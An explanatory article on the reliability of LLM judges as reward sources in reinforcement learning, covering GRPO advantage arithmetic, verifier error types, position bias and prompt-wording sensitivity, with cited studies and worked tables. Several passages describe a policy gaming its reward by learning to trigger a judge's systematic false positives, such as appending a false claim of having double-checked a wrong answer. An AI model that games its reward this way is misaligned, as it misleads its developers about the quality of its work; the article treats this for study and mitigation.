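# How reliable are LLM judges as a source of reward in reinforcement learning?

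## How does an LLM judge's verdict become a training signal?

Developers first train a large language model (LLM) to predict text, then usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model, called the policy, writes answers to prompts, a checker called the verifier scores them, and a training program adjusts the policy's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, the verifier can be a short program that compares a final answer with an answer key or runs the code against a set of tests. Researchers call this version reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

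Much of what people want from a language model can't be checked automatically. According to *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026), many open-ended tasks have no automatic verifier of overall quality, several requirements to meet at once, and more than one valid response. For example, two good replies to a patient seeking medical advice may have hardly a sentence in common, so a comparison with a stored text would fail at least one of them. Developers therefore have a second language model, the judge, evaluate the responses, and they use its verdict as the reward.

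Training then maximises the judge reward, the score the judge gives, but the developers want to maximise the true reward, the score a correct checker would give. A judge is a reliable source of reward to the extent that raising the judge reward also raises the true reward.

### The training loop

Most of the work on this question uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method that Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. In each training step, the policy samples several answers to each prompt in a batch, and the answers to the same prompt form a group. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question, though 8 or 16 is common. Sampling is random, so the answers differ, and on a prompt of moderate difficulty some will be right and others wrong.

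The judge reads the prompt and a group of answers and returns its verdicts, which the training program turns into one number per answer. The program calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average from its number and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. It then raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one, in proportion to the advantage's size. A clipping rule limits how far a single update can move the probabilities, and a penalty term discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. The updated model then answers the next batch of prompts, and the process repeats.

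An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains an additional network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network and uses the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt instead. Each answer is then judged by how far its score is above or below that average. If a judge gives every answer one point too many, subtracting the average removes the error. If every answer in a group gets the same score, the group produces no update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, put the share of such groups at 44% for groups of eight, on a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with known solve rates.

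The judge may write out long, careful reasoning before giving a score, but this loop uses only the score to update the policy.

### Four forms of judging

The simplest method is to show the judge one answer and ask for a score, say from 1 to 10, which takes one call per answer. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, warned that single scores may miss small differences between two answers and may shift when the judge model changes. The first problem is worse for GRPO, because the policy learns nothing from a group of answers that all receive the same score. *Open Rubric System* (2026) similarly criticizes scoring answers one at a time under fixed criteria, and proposes comparing them instead.

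In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and names the better one or declares a tie. The program then has to convert these verdicts on pairs into a number for each answer. *AudioRSI* (2026), which trains a model to reason about audio and uses the same model as critic, counts a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and averages an answer's results against all the others in its group. It then adds this average, with a weight, to a reward for the correct final answer. Comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons for eight answers and 120 for sixteen. These numbers double if the judge sees each pair in both orders to guard against position bias, its tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. A win rate is also purely relative, so the best of eight bad answers can still get a full score.

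A third form gives the judge a reference answer to compare with. Zheng and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 as the judge on ten mathematics questions, each presented in both answer orders. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. It failed in 6 when the prompt told it to work out the problem first, and in 3 when it solved the problem in a separate call and then received its own solution as the reference. GPT-4 misgraded elementary problems that it could solve, so some of the errors came from seeing a wrong answer while grading. The sample is tiny and the model is from 2023, so these failure rates don't apply to current judges, though the same mechanism might affect them.

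The fourth form is the rubric, a list of criteria that the judge checks. If criterion *j* has weight *w*ⱼ, and *c*ⱼ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it does not, the reward is

*r* = (Σ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ) / (Σ *w*ⱼ).

A rubric might have two essential criteria with a weight of 1.0 each, an important one with a weight of 0.7, and one with a weight of 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. An answer that meets all but the important criterion earns 2.9 out of 3.6, or 0.81. The developer can also give the judge the whole list and ask for a single overall score, which avoids having to choose weights but hides how the judge combined the criteria. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the rubric scores of two answers show which is better, but a preference between them doesn't show which criteria either one met. With separate criteria, a developer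 can at least find out where the judge went wrong.

### Two accounts of training with a judge

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), at the data company Scale AI, describe a complete run of this kind in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Their policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and their judge was OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. They collected about 20,000 prompts each in medicine and science, and had stronger OpenAI models write a rubric of 7 to 20 items for each prompt from a reference answer. During training, the policy sampled 16 answers per prompt, the judge scored them, and GRPO used the scores to update the policy.

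In one of the study's comparisons of judging methods, researchers trained policies on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and tested them on 1,000 others. A policy trained with a judge that scored each answer from 1 to 10 reached 23.9%. Adding a reference answer to the judge's prompt raised the score to 31.7%. Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers raised it to 35.9%, slightly above the 34.8% reached with the physicians' rubrics, while rubrics written without a reference gave 32.0%. The judging method therefore changed the result by up to twelve points, and much of the gain came from correct answers supplied beforehand.

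The headline result, a relative improvement of up to 31% on HealthBench over direct scoring, calls for some caution. In that comparison gpt-4o-mini also graded the final test, so the policy may have learned some of that model's preferences along with better medicine. The physicians' rubrics limit this problem but don't remove it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions with fixed correct answers, the relative gain was up to 7%. The two tests differ in too many ways to compare the percentages directly, but the GPQA-Diamond result depends least on a judge.

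*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) adds a stage before the policy's training, in which the judge itself is trained with reinforcement learning, because models of moderate size often struggle with long instructions and structured output. Several frontier models score sample answers against the rubric, and their median score on each criterion becomes the target. The judge then earns reward for producing output in a valid format and for matching the targets. Using the median filters out an error made by a single frontier model, but the judge is still trained to reproduce errors that most of them share.

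### What one wrong verdict does to a group

With rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G for a group of *G* answers, the advantage of answer *i* is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − μ) / σ,

where μ is the mean of the group's rewards and σ their standard deviation. If the judge gives only 1 or 0, and accepts *k* of the *G* answers, then μ = *k*/*G* and, as Bay and Yearick spell out, σ = √(*k*(*G* − *k*)) / *G*.

Suppose the policy writes eight answers, three of them right, and the judge makes no mistakes. The rewards have a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.484, so each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = +1.29 and each wrong one gets −0.375 / 0.484 = −0.77. If the judge also accepts one of the wrong answers, four of the eight get a reward of 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages become +1 and −1. The update then reinforces that wrong answer as strongly as each right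 one. It also reinforces the right answers less than before and penalizes the four rejected answers more.

| Group of eight answers | Judge accepts | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three right, no mistake | 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Three right, one wrong answer also accepted | 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Three right, one of them rejected | 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| None right, one wrong answer accepted | 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |

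In the last row, all eight answers are wrong, so with a correct judge the prompt would have had no effect on the policy. Because the judge mistakenly accepts one, training pushes the policy strongly toward a wrong answer. That answer's advantage is twice as large as the one a right answer gets in the first row. On hard prompts, wrongly accepted answers have fewer right answers to compete with.

Bay and Yearick prove that the whole update equals σ times the difference between the average direction that favours the accepted answers and the average direction that favours the rejected ones. In the second row, a quarter of the pull towards accepted answers is therefore towards the wrong one. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by σ. This changes the numbers, but the wrong answer's advantage still flips sign, from −0.375 to +0.5.

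Graded scores don't solve this problem, because dividing by σ magnifies even small differences. If eight answers all deserve 0.81 under the rubric above, but the judge wrongly credits one with the missing criterion, that answer scores 1.0. The gap is only 0.19, yet the advantages are +2.65 and −0.38, the same as if the judge had given that answer 1 and the others 0. GRPO keeps the pattern of scores within the group but discards their scale. When answers are nearly equal, a slight and irrelevant preference of the judge can therefore determine the whole update.

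### Kinds of error

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines a verifier's mistakes by comparing its verdict on each answer with that of a hypothetical perfect verifier. A false positive is a wrong answer that the real verifier rewards, and a false negative is a right answer that it does not reward. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that are rewarded, and the false-negative rate is the share of right answers that are not.

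Their second distinction is between random and systematic errors. Given whether the answer is right, a random error does not depend on the prompt or the answer. It is usually modeled as flipping the verdict with a fixed probability. Nothing the policy writes can change that probability, so the error rates stay constant throughout training. On average, the errors only shrink the gap in reward between right and wrong answers, multiplying it by Youden's J (one minus the sum of the two error rates). A systematic error depends on some property of the prompt or the answer. Egashira and colleagues give the examples of a verifier that accepts any number close enough to the correct one and a verifier that accepts any answer containing a certain keyword. The rates of systematic errors can change during training, because the policy may learn to trigger errors that raise its reward and avoid those that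 lower it.

In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Exploitability therefore depends on the policy as well as the judge. For example, if a judge accepted any answer written in Latin hexameters, training could not reinforce that trigger in a policy that never wrote them.

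These definitions assume a standard of correctness, which can be disputed even in mathematics. Gupta and Joshi note that a correct result from faulty steps counts as a false positive if the designer wanted valid reasoning. A perfect verifier is even harder to obtain for an essay or a piece of medical advice, so a researcher who wants to count errors has to use some trusted check in its place. Egashira and colleagues also consider only verdicts of 1 or 0. For a graded score, the natural analogue of a false positive is a score higher than the answer deserves, and under the group arithmetic even a small excess can matter.

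### Agreement with people on a fixed test

LLM judges began as a tool for evaluation. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues wanted to know which chatbots people preferred, but collecting human votes was slow and expensive. Older automatic measures, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, did not work for open-ended questions. The researchers wrote 80 two-part questions (MT-bench) and collected answers from six models. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs, with the people casting about 3,000 votes. On the first part of the questions, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, while two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. The paper concluded that a strong LLM judge agrees with people over 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other, and this finding did much to make LLM judging respectable.

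The figure is sound for what it measured, but judging answers during training is harder. Leaving out ties, which here include cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places, reduced the comparisons between GPT-4 and people from 1,343 to 859. With ties included, agreement was 66%, compared with 63% between people. A training program can't leave out ties so easily, because each answer in the group needs a score. Agreement also rose with the difference in strength between the two chatbots, from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Since all the answers in a GRPO group come from the same policy, 70% is probably a better guide to training than the average, though it isn't a forecast, because some of those answers may still differ clearly in quality.

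An average also doesn't show which errors a judge makes. Two judges with 85% agreement may be very different sources of reward if one errs at random and the other wrongly favours answers containing a phrase that the policy can learn to use.

A deeper problem is that training keeps changing the answers that reach the judge, so its error rate on a fixed test set may no longer apply. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 wrong answers, 20 of which end with a sentence claiming that the author has double-checked the result. The judge accepts those 20 and rejects the other 980, so its false-positive rate is 2%. During training, the policy writes eight wrong answers to a hard prompt, and one ends with that sentence. The judge accepts only that answer, which receives an advantage of +2.65, and the update makes the sentence a little more common. Once half of the policy's wrong answers contain the sentence,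 the judge's false-positive rate on the policy's answers is 50%, even though the judge has not changed and its rate on the original test set is still 2%.

Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in their survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe the general problem for reward models, which are networks trained to predict scores. As training changes the policy, its outputs move further from the reward model's training data, and the reward model has to extrapolate. A prompted judge faces much the same problem as the policy's answers move away from those used to validate the judge.

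Direct measurements of the shift are scarce. Gupta and Joshi observe that almost every error rate in the literature comes from a fixed set of outputs. They report that, for a verifier working without a reference answer, the share of wrong answers it correctly rejected fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as stronger models wrote the answers. That experiment took place outside reinforcement learning, so it shows that a verifier's error rate depends heavily on which model writes the answers, but it doesn't show how much the rate would change in a given training run. Errors could also become less frequent during training, since a policy can learn to avoid the formats in which a verifier wrongly rejects right answers.

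Shao and colleagues noted in 2024 that an old reward model may no longer suffice for the current policy, and they tried retraining it on the policy's latest answers, mixed with 10% of older data. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) applies the same idea to rubrics, drawing new criteria from the policy's answers during training because a fixed list may be incomplete or become obsolete. Both remedies need a person or model to assess the new answers correctly, and developers brought in a judge because they had no cheap way to do that.

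## How much does the order of the answers change the verdict?

Position bias is the easiest of a judge's errors to detect, because the test needs no correct answer. A researcher shows the judge two answers, then swaps them and asks again. Only the order has changed, so if the judge now prefers the other answer, at least one of the verdicts is wrong. Developers can run this test on the policy's latest answers at any point in training, with one extra call to the judge per pair.

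### Consistency and direction

Researchers measure a judge's consistency and its favouritism towards one position in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues define consistency as the percentage of pairs on which the judge gives the same result after the two answers swap places. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) calls the direction and degree of favouritism preference fairness. Most of the judges that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2023 favoured the first answer, but the survey gives ChatGPT as an example of a judge that preferred the second.

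A judge can be inconsistent with or without an overall lean towards one position. One that always picks the first answer has a consistency of zero and the strongest possible lean, while one that picks at random has a consistency of 50% and no lean. A judge might also favour the first answer on mathematics questions and the second on essays, so its average lean could be zero even though the order affects its verdicts on both.

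Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, used both measures and added a third, repetition stability, which checks whether a judge gives the same verdict when given the same prompt again. Without it, a researcher can't tell whether a verdict changed because of the order or at random. They tested 12 judges on 22 tasks from MT-Bench and DevBench, a set of software development tasks. In the version published in 2025, they conclude that the bias is not due to chance and that it varies significantly between judges and between tasks. The bias depended only weakly on the length of the texts in the prompt but strongly on the gap in quality between the two answers, and the order mattered most when the answers were close in quality.

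### Why close pairs suffer most

A simple model shows why this happens. Let *q* be the difference in quality between the two answers, positive when the first is better, and let *b* be the judge's bias towards the first slot. The first answer then wins with probability σ(*q* + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*) turns any number into a probability. If the better answer moves to the second slot, the bias works against it and its chance becomes σ(*q* − *b*). With *b* = 0.8, the model gives these chances for the better answer:

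| Quality difference *q* | Better answer first | Better answer second | Average of both orders | No bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The bias is the same in every row. When one answer is slightly better, the bias can make the judge more likely to choose the worse one, but it hardly changes the odds when one answer is much better. So the finding about close pairs doesn't require the judge to become more biased when the answers are similar. This is a problem for GRPO, since many of the answers in a group will be close in quality.

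### Estimates for recent judges

*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) fits a model of this kind, with an added option for ties, to real verdicts and shows that estimating the bias requires both orders. One order gives only the sum *q* + *b*, so a small advantage in quality plus a good slot looks the same as a large advantage in quality. The second order gives *q* − *b*. Half the sum of the two figures is the quality difference, and half their difference is the bias.

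Three judges compared pairs of news summaries in both orders, with a prompt that allowed only a single letter as output. The paper's bias parameter β is half of *b*, and a negative value means the judge favours the second answer. The fourth column below is calculated from β for two equally good answers, ignoring ties. The last two columns count the pairs in which the same slot won in both orders.

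| Judge | β | *b* | Chance that the second answer wins | Second slot won both times | First slot won both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | −0.22 | 55% | 68 | 38 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | −1.14 | 76% | 273 | 27 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | −2.35 | −4.70 | 99% | 794 | 1 |

For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the range of plausible values includes zero. The estimate for Claude-Haiku-4.5 may be too low. When Zhang and colleagues tried their method on a simulated judge with a true β of 2.0, it estimated 1.40, probably because the method initially assumes biases are near zero and moves away from that assumption only slowly. The raw counts don't depend on that assumption, and at 794 to 1 they leave little doubt about the direction of the bias.

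Claude Haiku 4.5 does not show strong position bias in every test, however. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench in March and April 2026. It showed every pair in both orders and measured position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of comparisons won by the answer shown first. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.041, close to GPT-4o-mini at 0.047. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest value, 0.002, and Qwen 3 8B the highest, 0.192, which means that the first answer won either 69% or 31% of the time. The two studies differ in task, prompt and measure, and neither shows which of these differences explains why Claude Haiku 4.5 did better here.

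Even the direction of GPT-4o-mini's position bias is unclear. It favoured the second summary in the BayesJudge data, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) the first answer won the majority of verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. That count measures position bias only if each answer appeared equally often in each position, because otherwise the better answers may have come first more often. Still, the safest reading is that a published bias figure applies to a particular combination of judge, prompt and task, and developers need to measure the bias again for their own combination.

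In tests by Norman and colleagues, stronger models had less position bias on average, but there were large exceptions. GPT-5.4 scored 0.083, while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.013. Before running the tests, the researchers predicted that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, which reason before answering, would all score below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

Norman and colleagues also warn against treating repeatability as validity. A judge that always picked the first answer would give the same verdicts on every run. When the researchers reran the same comparisons, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly the same verdicts each time, with a reliability of at least 0.95, yet they had the two strongest position biases of the 21 judges.

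### A judge that swings by 46 points

The largest effect comes from Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They tested several small judges on benchmarks of answer pairs in which one answer was known to be better. They ran each test with the answers in one fixed order, then with every pair reversed, then with the order chosen at random for each pair. On PPE-IFEval, a benchmark of how well answers follow instructions, the judge RRM-7B scored 29.6% in one fixed order and 75.8% in the other, a difference of 46.2 points.

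A swing that large is possible only if the benchmark tends to place the better answer in the same slot, because otherwise a bias towards one slot would lower accuracy about equally in either order. With random order, RRM-7B scored 51.0%, which is about chance. A developer who had tested it only in the favourable order would have believed it was right three times out of four, and would then have trained a policy on a nearly random reward.

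RRM-7B was an outlier, with accuracy that varied by 22.1 points between the three arrangements, averaged over six benchmarks. Two versions of another judge, RM-R1-7B, varied by 4.6 and 6.2 points. Even these smaller variations matter when developers choose between judges whose accuracies are only a few points apart.

### Order inside a rubric

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that the order of the score options can sway a judge even when it scores one answer at a time. Choosing a score from a list of described options is in effect answering a multiple-choice question.

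They tested six open-weight judges with a five-point scale on four datasets. For each answer, they listed the scores in ten different orders, with each score in each position twice. An unbiased judge would therefore pick each position 20% of the time, whatever the quality of the answers. On SummEval, the news summaries that Zhang and colleagues also used, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31.4% of the time and the first only 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B did the opposite, picking the first position 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B was almost even. All the judges had the same prompts, so the direction of the bias depends on the model.

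The order of the criteria also matters when a judge scores several in one call. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues moved each criterion to different positions in the list and compared its average scores. Position had a statistically significant effect in 58 of 60 combinations of judge, dataset and criterion. In the worst case, Qwen3.5-9B's scores for the same criterion differed by 0.80 points on the five-point scale, depending only on its position.

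GRPO would cancel out such a shift only if it were equal for all the answers in a group, and in practice it isn't. An answer that clearly deserves a 2 may get a 2 in any order, while the order can decide whether a borderline answer gets a 3 or a 4. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues ranked four answers to each prompt twice, once with scores averaged over the ten orders and once with the standard order repeated ten times. The top answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes probably come from ties, since a fixed order tends to produce whole-number scores and averaging over ten orders produces finer ones. This would also explain why the top answer changed on 21% to 38% of prompts with GPT-OSS-120B, even though it was the least biased judge.

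### What the order does in training

The rest of this argument, up to the remedies, is a calculation from the simple model above and not a result of training runs.

Position bias is a systematic error, but the policy can't directly exploit it because the training program decides where each answer goes in the judge's prompt. The policy can't learn to put its answer in the better slot the way it could learn to add a sentence that the judge likes. The bias does harm by affecting comparisons within a group, and that effect depends on how the program assigns the slots.

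Suppose first that the program draws the order at random for each comparison. The better answer then wins with a probability equal to the average of σ(*q* + *b*) and σ(*q* − *b*). For any positive *q* this average is above one half, however large the bias, so the reward still favours the better answer in the long run. But the bias reduces the better answer's edge, which is the amount by which this probability exceeds one half. Random order is therefore a good remedy only when the bias is mild. With *b* = 0.8, the edge shrinks by 14% at *q* = 0.2 and by 3% at *q* = 3, so the relative loss is larger for close pairs. With a bias of 4.7, which Zhang and colleagues estimated for Claude-Haiku-4.5, the edge shrinks by 96% at *q* = 0.2 and by 83% at *q* = 3.

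GRPO makes position bias harder to notice, because its rescaling keeps updates about as large even when the judge's verdicts carry less information. In an extreme case, the judge always picks the answer shown first, and the program compares every pair among eight answers, always showing the earlier sample first. The first sample wins all seven of its comparisons and the last loses all seven, so their advantages are +1.53 and −1.53. The whole update is noise, because the order in which the policy sampled the answers is unrelated to their quality.

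Other programs compare each answer with one reference answer, and may always put the policy's answer in the same slot. Suppose an unbiased judge would prefer two answers to the reference with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.60. If *b* = 2 and the policy's answer is always in the favoured slot, these probabilities rise to 0.76 and 0.92. The better answer is still ahead, but the gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.16.

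When the judge gives only wins and losses, the favoured slot also leaves more groups without an update, because a group produces none if all its answers win. If eight answers each have a 0.60 chance of winning, all eight win in fewer than 2% of groups. In the favoured slot, all eight win in about half of groups. A developer can also use the unfavoured slot to widen the gap between answers once the policy usually beats the reference. If two answers win with probabilities of 0.76 and 0.92, moving them to that slot would bring these back to 0.30 and 0.60.

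With a fixed slot, position bias at least shifts every answer in the group in the same direction. If the program instead draws the order separately for each answer, a weaker answer may get the favored slot and beat the reference with probability 0.76, while a better one gets the other slot and beats the same reference with probability 0.17. The random order has then reversed their ranking. If there is only enough compute for one comparison per answer, it is probably better to draw one order for the whole group.

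A direct test would train the same policy several times with the same judge, changing only which answer the judge sees first. Xu, Liu and colleagues did the closest training run in these studies, but they used both orders throughout, so they can't show what a single order would have done. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues did not train a policy.

### Judging both orders

In the run by Xu, Liu and colleagues, the policy writes a reference answer to each prompt by choosing the most probable token at every step. It then samples six more answers, and the judge compares each of them with the reference twice, once in each order. An answer's reward is the share of those two comparisons it wins, so it can be 0, ½ or 1. This takes 12 judge calls per prompt, twice as many as using a single order, while comparing all pairs among the six answers in both orders would take 30.

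Judging each pair in both orders gives the same average reward as judging it once in a random order, but removes the randomness due to order. If the judge always picks the answer in the same position, every answer wins once and loses once against each opponent, every reward is ½, and the group produces no update. The developer has wasted some money, but the policy hasn't learned anything false. A very biased judge will therefore leave many prompts with no effect on training, and swapping the order can't supply the missing information about which answer is better.

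Verdicts that stay the same when the answers are swapped are more reliable than single verdicts. If the two verdicts are independent given *q* and *b*, the odds that a consistent verdict favours the better answer are e^(2*q*), which does not depend on the bias. At *q* = 1, a consistent verdict is right 88% of the time, compared with 73% for a single verdict from an unbiased judge. Xu, Liu and colleagues used this in a separate experiment with Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse answers. They kept only the pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders.

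In their GRPO run, the policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, started with an average of 46.8 on tests of instruction following and general helpfulness. It reached 52.3 with RM-R1 as the judge and 55.4 with the researchers' own judge. These results look good, but they are weak evidence about the effect of swapping, because the researchers' judge also writes a rubric for each prompt and was trained differently. Any of these differences could account for the extra 3.1 points.

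### Averaging over orders in a rubric

With five score options, there are too many orders to try them all. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues measured how much a judge's agreement with human ratings improves when a developer uses only a few. Three different orders gave 70% of the improvement from ten, and five gave 87%. Asking ten times in the same order gave only 8%, so almost all of the improvement came from changing the order. Random orders did about as well as carefully balanced ones.

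Scores averaged over ten balanced orders agreed detectably better with people's judgments than scores from repeating the standard order in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, and were never detectably worse. Most of those 8 involved a strongly biased judge. For a judge like GPT-OSS-120B, the gain may not be worth tripling the cost of every score.

Changing the prompt would take less compute, but it worked less well. Telling the judges to ignore the order of the options reduced the bias by 1%, and asking for a step-by-step check reduced it by 8%. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced it by about a third, but a significant bias remained in 11 of 12 combinations. Presenting the options as running prose instead of a list made the bias worse.

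Longer reasoning does not reliably fix position bias either. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B on a set of short stories, the bias fell sharply from the low to the medium setting, then rose slightly at the high one. For pairs of answers, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that judging without written reasoning made extreme position bias less common, even in settings where it increased the average difference between the two orders. One possible explanation is that written reasoning turns a judge's slight initial preference for one slot into a firm verdict.

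### Training the judge for consistency

The remaining option is to reduce the bias in the judge itself, which takes more work at the start but requires fewer calls later. Xu, Liu and colleagues trained their judge with GRPO on pairs with a known better answer and shuffled the order of the answers. A judge that always picks the first answer is then right only half the time, so it can earn more reward only by judging the content of the answers. Across the three arrangements of the answers, the trained judge's accuracy varied by 1.3 points on average, compared with 22.1 for RRM-7B.

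The researchers credit the shuffling, but they did not train the same judge without it. An earlier judge of the same type, which learned only by imitating examples, already varied by just 2.5 points. The new judge also samples its verdicts with some randomness, which alone could produce differences of about a point. There is good evidence that the finished judge has little position bias, but weaker evidence that the shuffling is the reason.

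A stricter scheme would reward the judge only when it picks the better answer in both orders, so a judge that always picks the first slot would earn no reward. J1 (Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) and J4R, which uses a method called EIS-GRPO, were also trained for consistency across orders. *FairJudge* (2026) extends the idea to the format of judging by rewarding a judge when the scores it gives to single answers agree with its verdicts on pairs.

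Consistency can't be the only goal when training a judge, because a judge can become consistent without becoming more accurate. For example, a judge that always chose the longer answer would give the same verdict whichever answer came first.

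## How much does the wording of the judge's instructions change the verdict?

The training program can swap the order of the two answers at every comparison, but it usually sends the judge the same instructions throughout a run. The developer who writes those instructions chooses among many phrasings that seem to mean the same thing. If that choice affects the verdicts, it also affects what the policy learns.

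### Wording, meaning and chance

A judge may change its verdict on an answer because the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning, because their meaning changed, or because the model's output varies by chance. Prompt sensitivity is the effect of wording alone, so a test of it has to rule out the other two.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku changed its verdict when a rule was reworded but kept the same meaning. Haiku was judging an AI agent that had tried to collect prices from a competitor's website without checking the terms of service. It called this unsafe when the rule used "must not" and safe when the rule used "is prohibited from". In another case, GPT-5.4-mini judged a borderline marketing email unsafe under a strict policy and safe under a lenient one. Those policies set different thresholds, so a good judge might well change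 its verdict.

It isn't always clear whether a change in wording also changes the meaning. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert et al., 2026) treats asking whether a response is understandable as equivalent to asking whether it is clear and easy to comprehend. A dense legal paragraph could be understandable without being easy, so a judge that answers yes to one question and no to the other may have read both correctly. People who compared pairs of the study's prompts rated their equivalence at 76 out of 100 on average.

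Chance variation in a judge's verdicts depends largely on temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. Subasic and colleagues ran identical prompts five times and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.89 at a temperature near zero and 0.39 at 0.7. A researcher who compared two wordings at the higher temperature without rerunning either could easily mistake this randomness for an effect of the wording.

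### What the usual citations tested

Papers on training with judges often mention prompt sensitivity in a single clause with a citation or two. For example, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) cites Chen et al. (2024) and Shankar et al. (2024), but neither is good evidence of prompt sensitivity.

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) write in *Who Validates the Validators?* that judge prompts are sensitive to small changes in wording, but they cite other work for this and do not measure it. They studied nine practitioners who used a tool that helped them write criteria for a language model's outputs and checked the resulting tests against their own grades. As the practitioners graded, they refined their criteria, and some went back to change earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. It is a change in what the person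 wants, so it belongs with changes of meaning rather than wording. It matters for training because a developer who writes the judge's instructions before seeing many answers may later disagree with those instructions.

Chen and colleagues' *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* seems to be about the answers being judged, not the judge's instructions. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) cites it and another study on judges that overlook fallacies, defer to authority or favour attractive presentation. A judge could have all these faults and still give the same verdict however its prompt is worded.

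Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in a different paper also called *Judging the Judges*, had LLM judges mark answers to trivia questions under four sets of instructions, from 45 to 301 tokens long. The two short prompts only asked for a verdict. The two long ones added guidelines, and one of them also included examples. The best judges, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, agreed with people about equally well under all four prompts and seemed to gain slightly from more detail. The weaker judges got worse as the instructions grew. Because the prompts differed in length and detail, these results don't show the effect of rewording alone.

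### How often rewording changes a verdict

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) compared how often judges changed their verdicts when the instructions were reworded with how often they did so by chance. They gave 25 judges 880 items that people had already labelled, each with one of four tasks: checking a statement's accuracy, rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, choosing the more relevant of two passages, or choosing the better of two chatbot answers. They wrote five instruction templates per task. Each judge saw every item twice under each of two templates, so the repeats show how often its verdict changed by chance. All but one of the judges ran at temperature zero.

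The table gives the share of verdicts that changed for five of the judges.

| Judge | Accuracy, same prompt | Accuracy, reworded | Coherence, same prompt | Coherence, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.8% | 2.4% | 9.8% | 16.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 4.4% | 0.2% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.4% | 4.8% | 2.4% | 29.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 11.6% | 0.0% | 33.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7.8% | 9.6% | 25.8% | 28.0% |

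Bellibatlu and colleagues found that rewording the judge's instructions lowered agreement by an average of 18.1 percentage points for coherence, 5.7 for accuracy, 4.5 for preference and 3.4 for relevance. These averages exclude results where a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time. The team did not count models from the same company as independent evidence, because such models may share weaknesses. With that correction, only the losses for coherence and accuracy were reliably above two points, the smallest loss the team considered meaningful.

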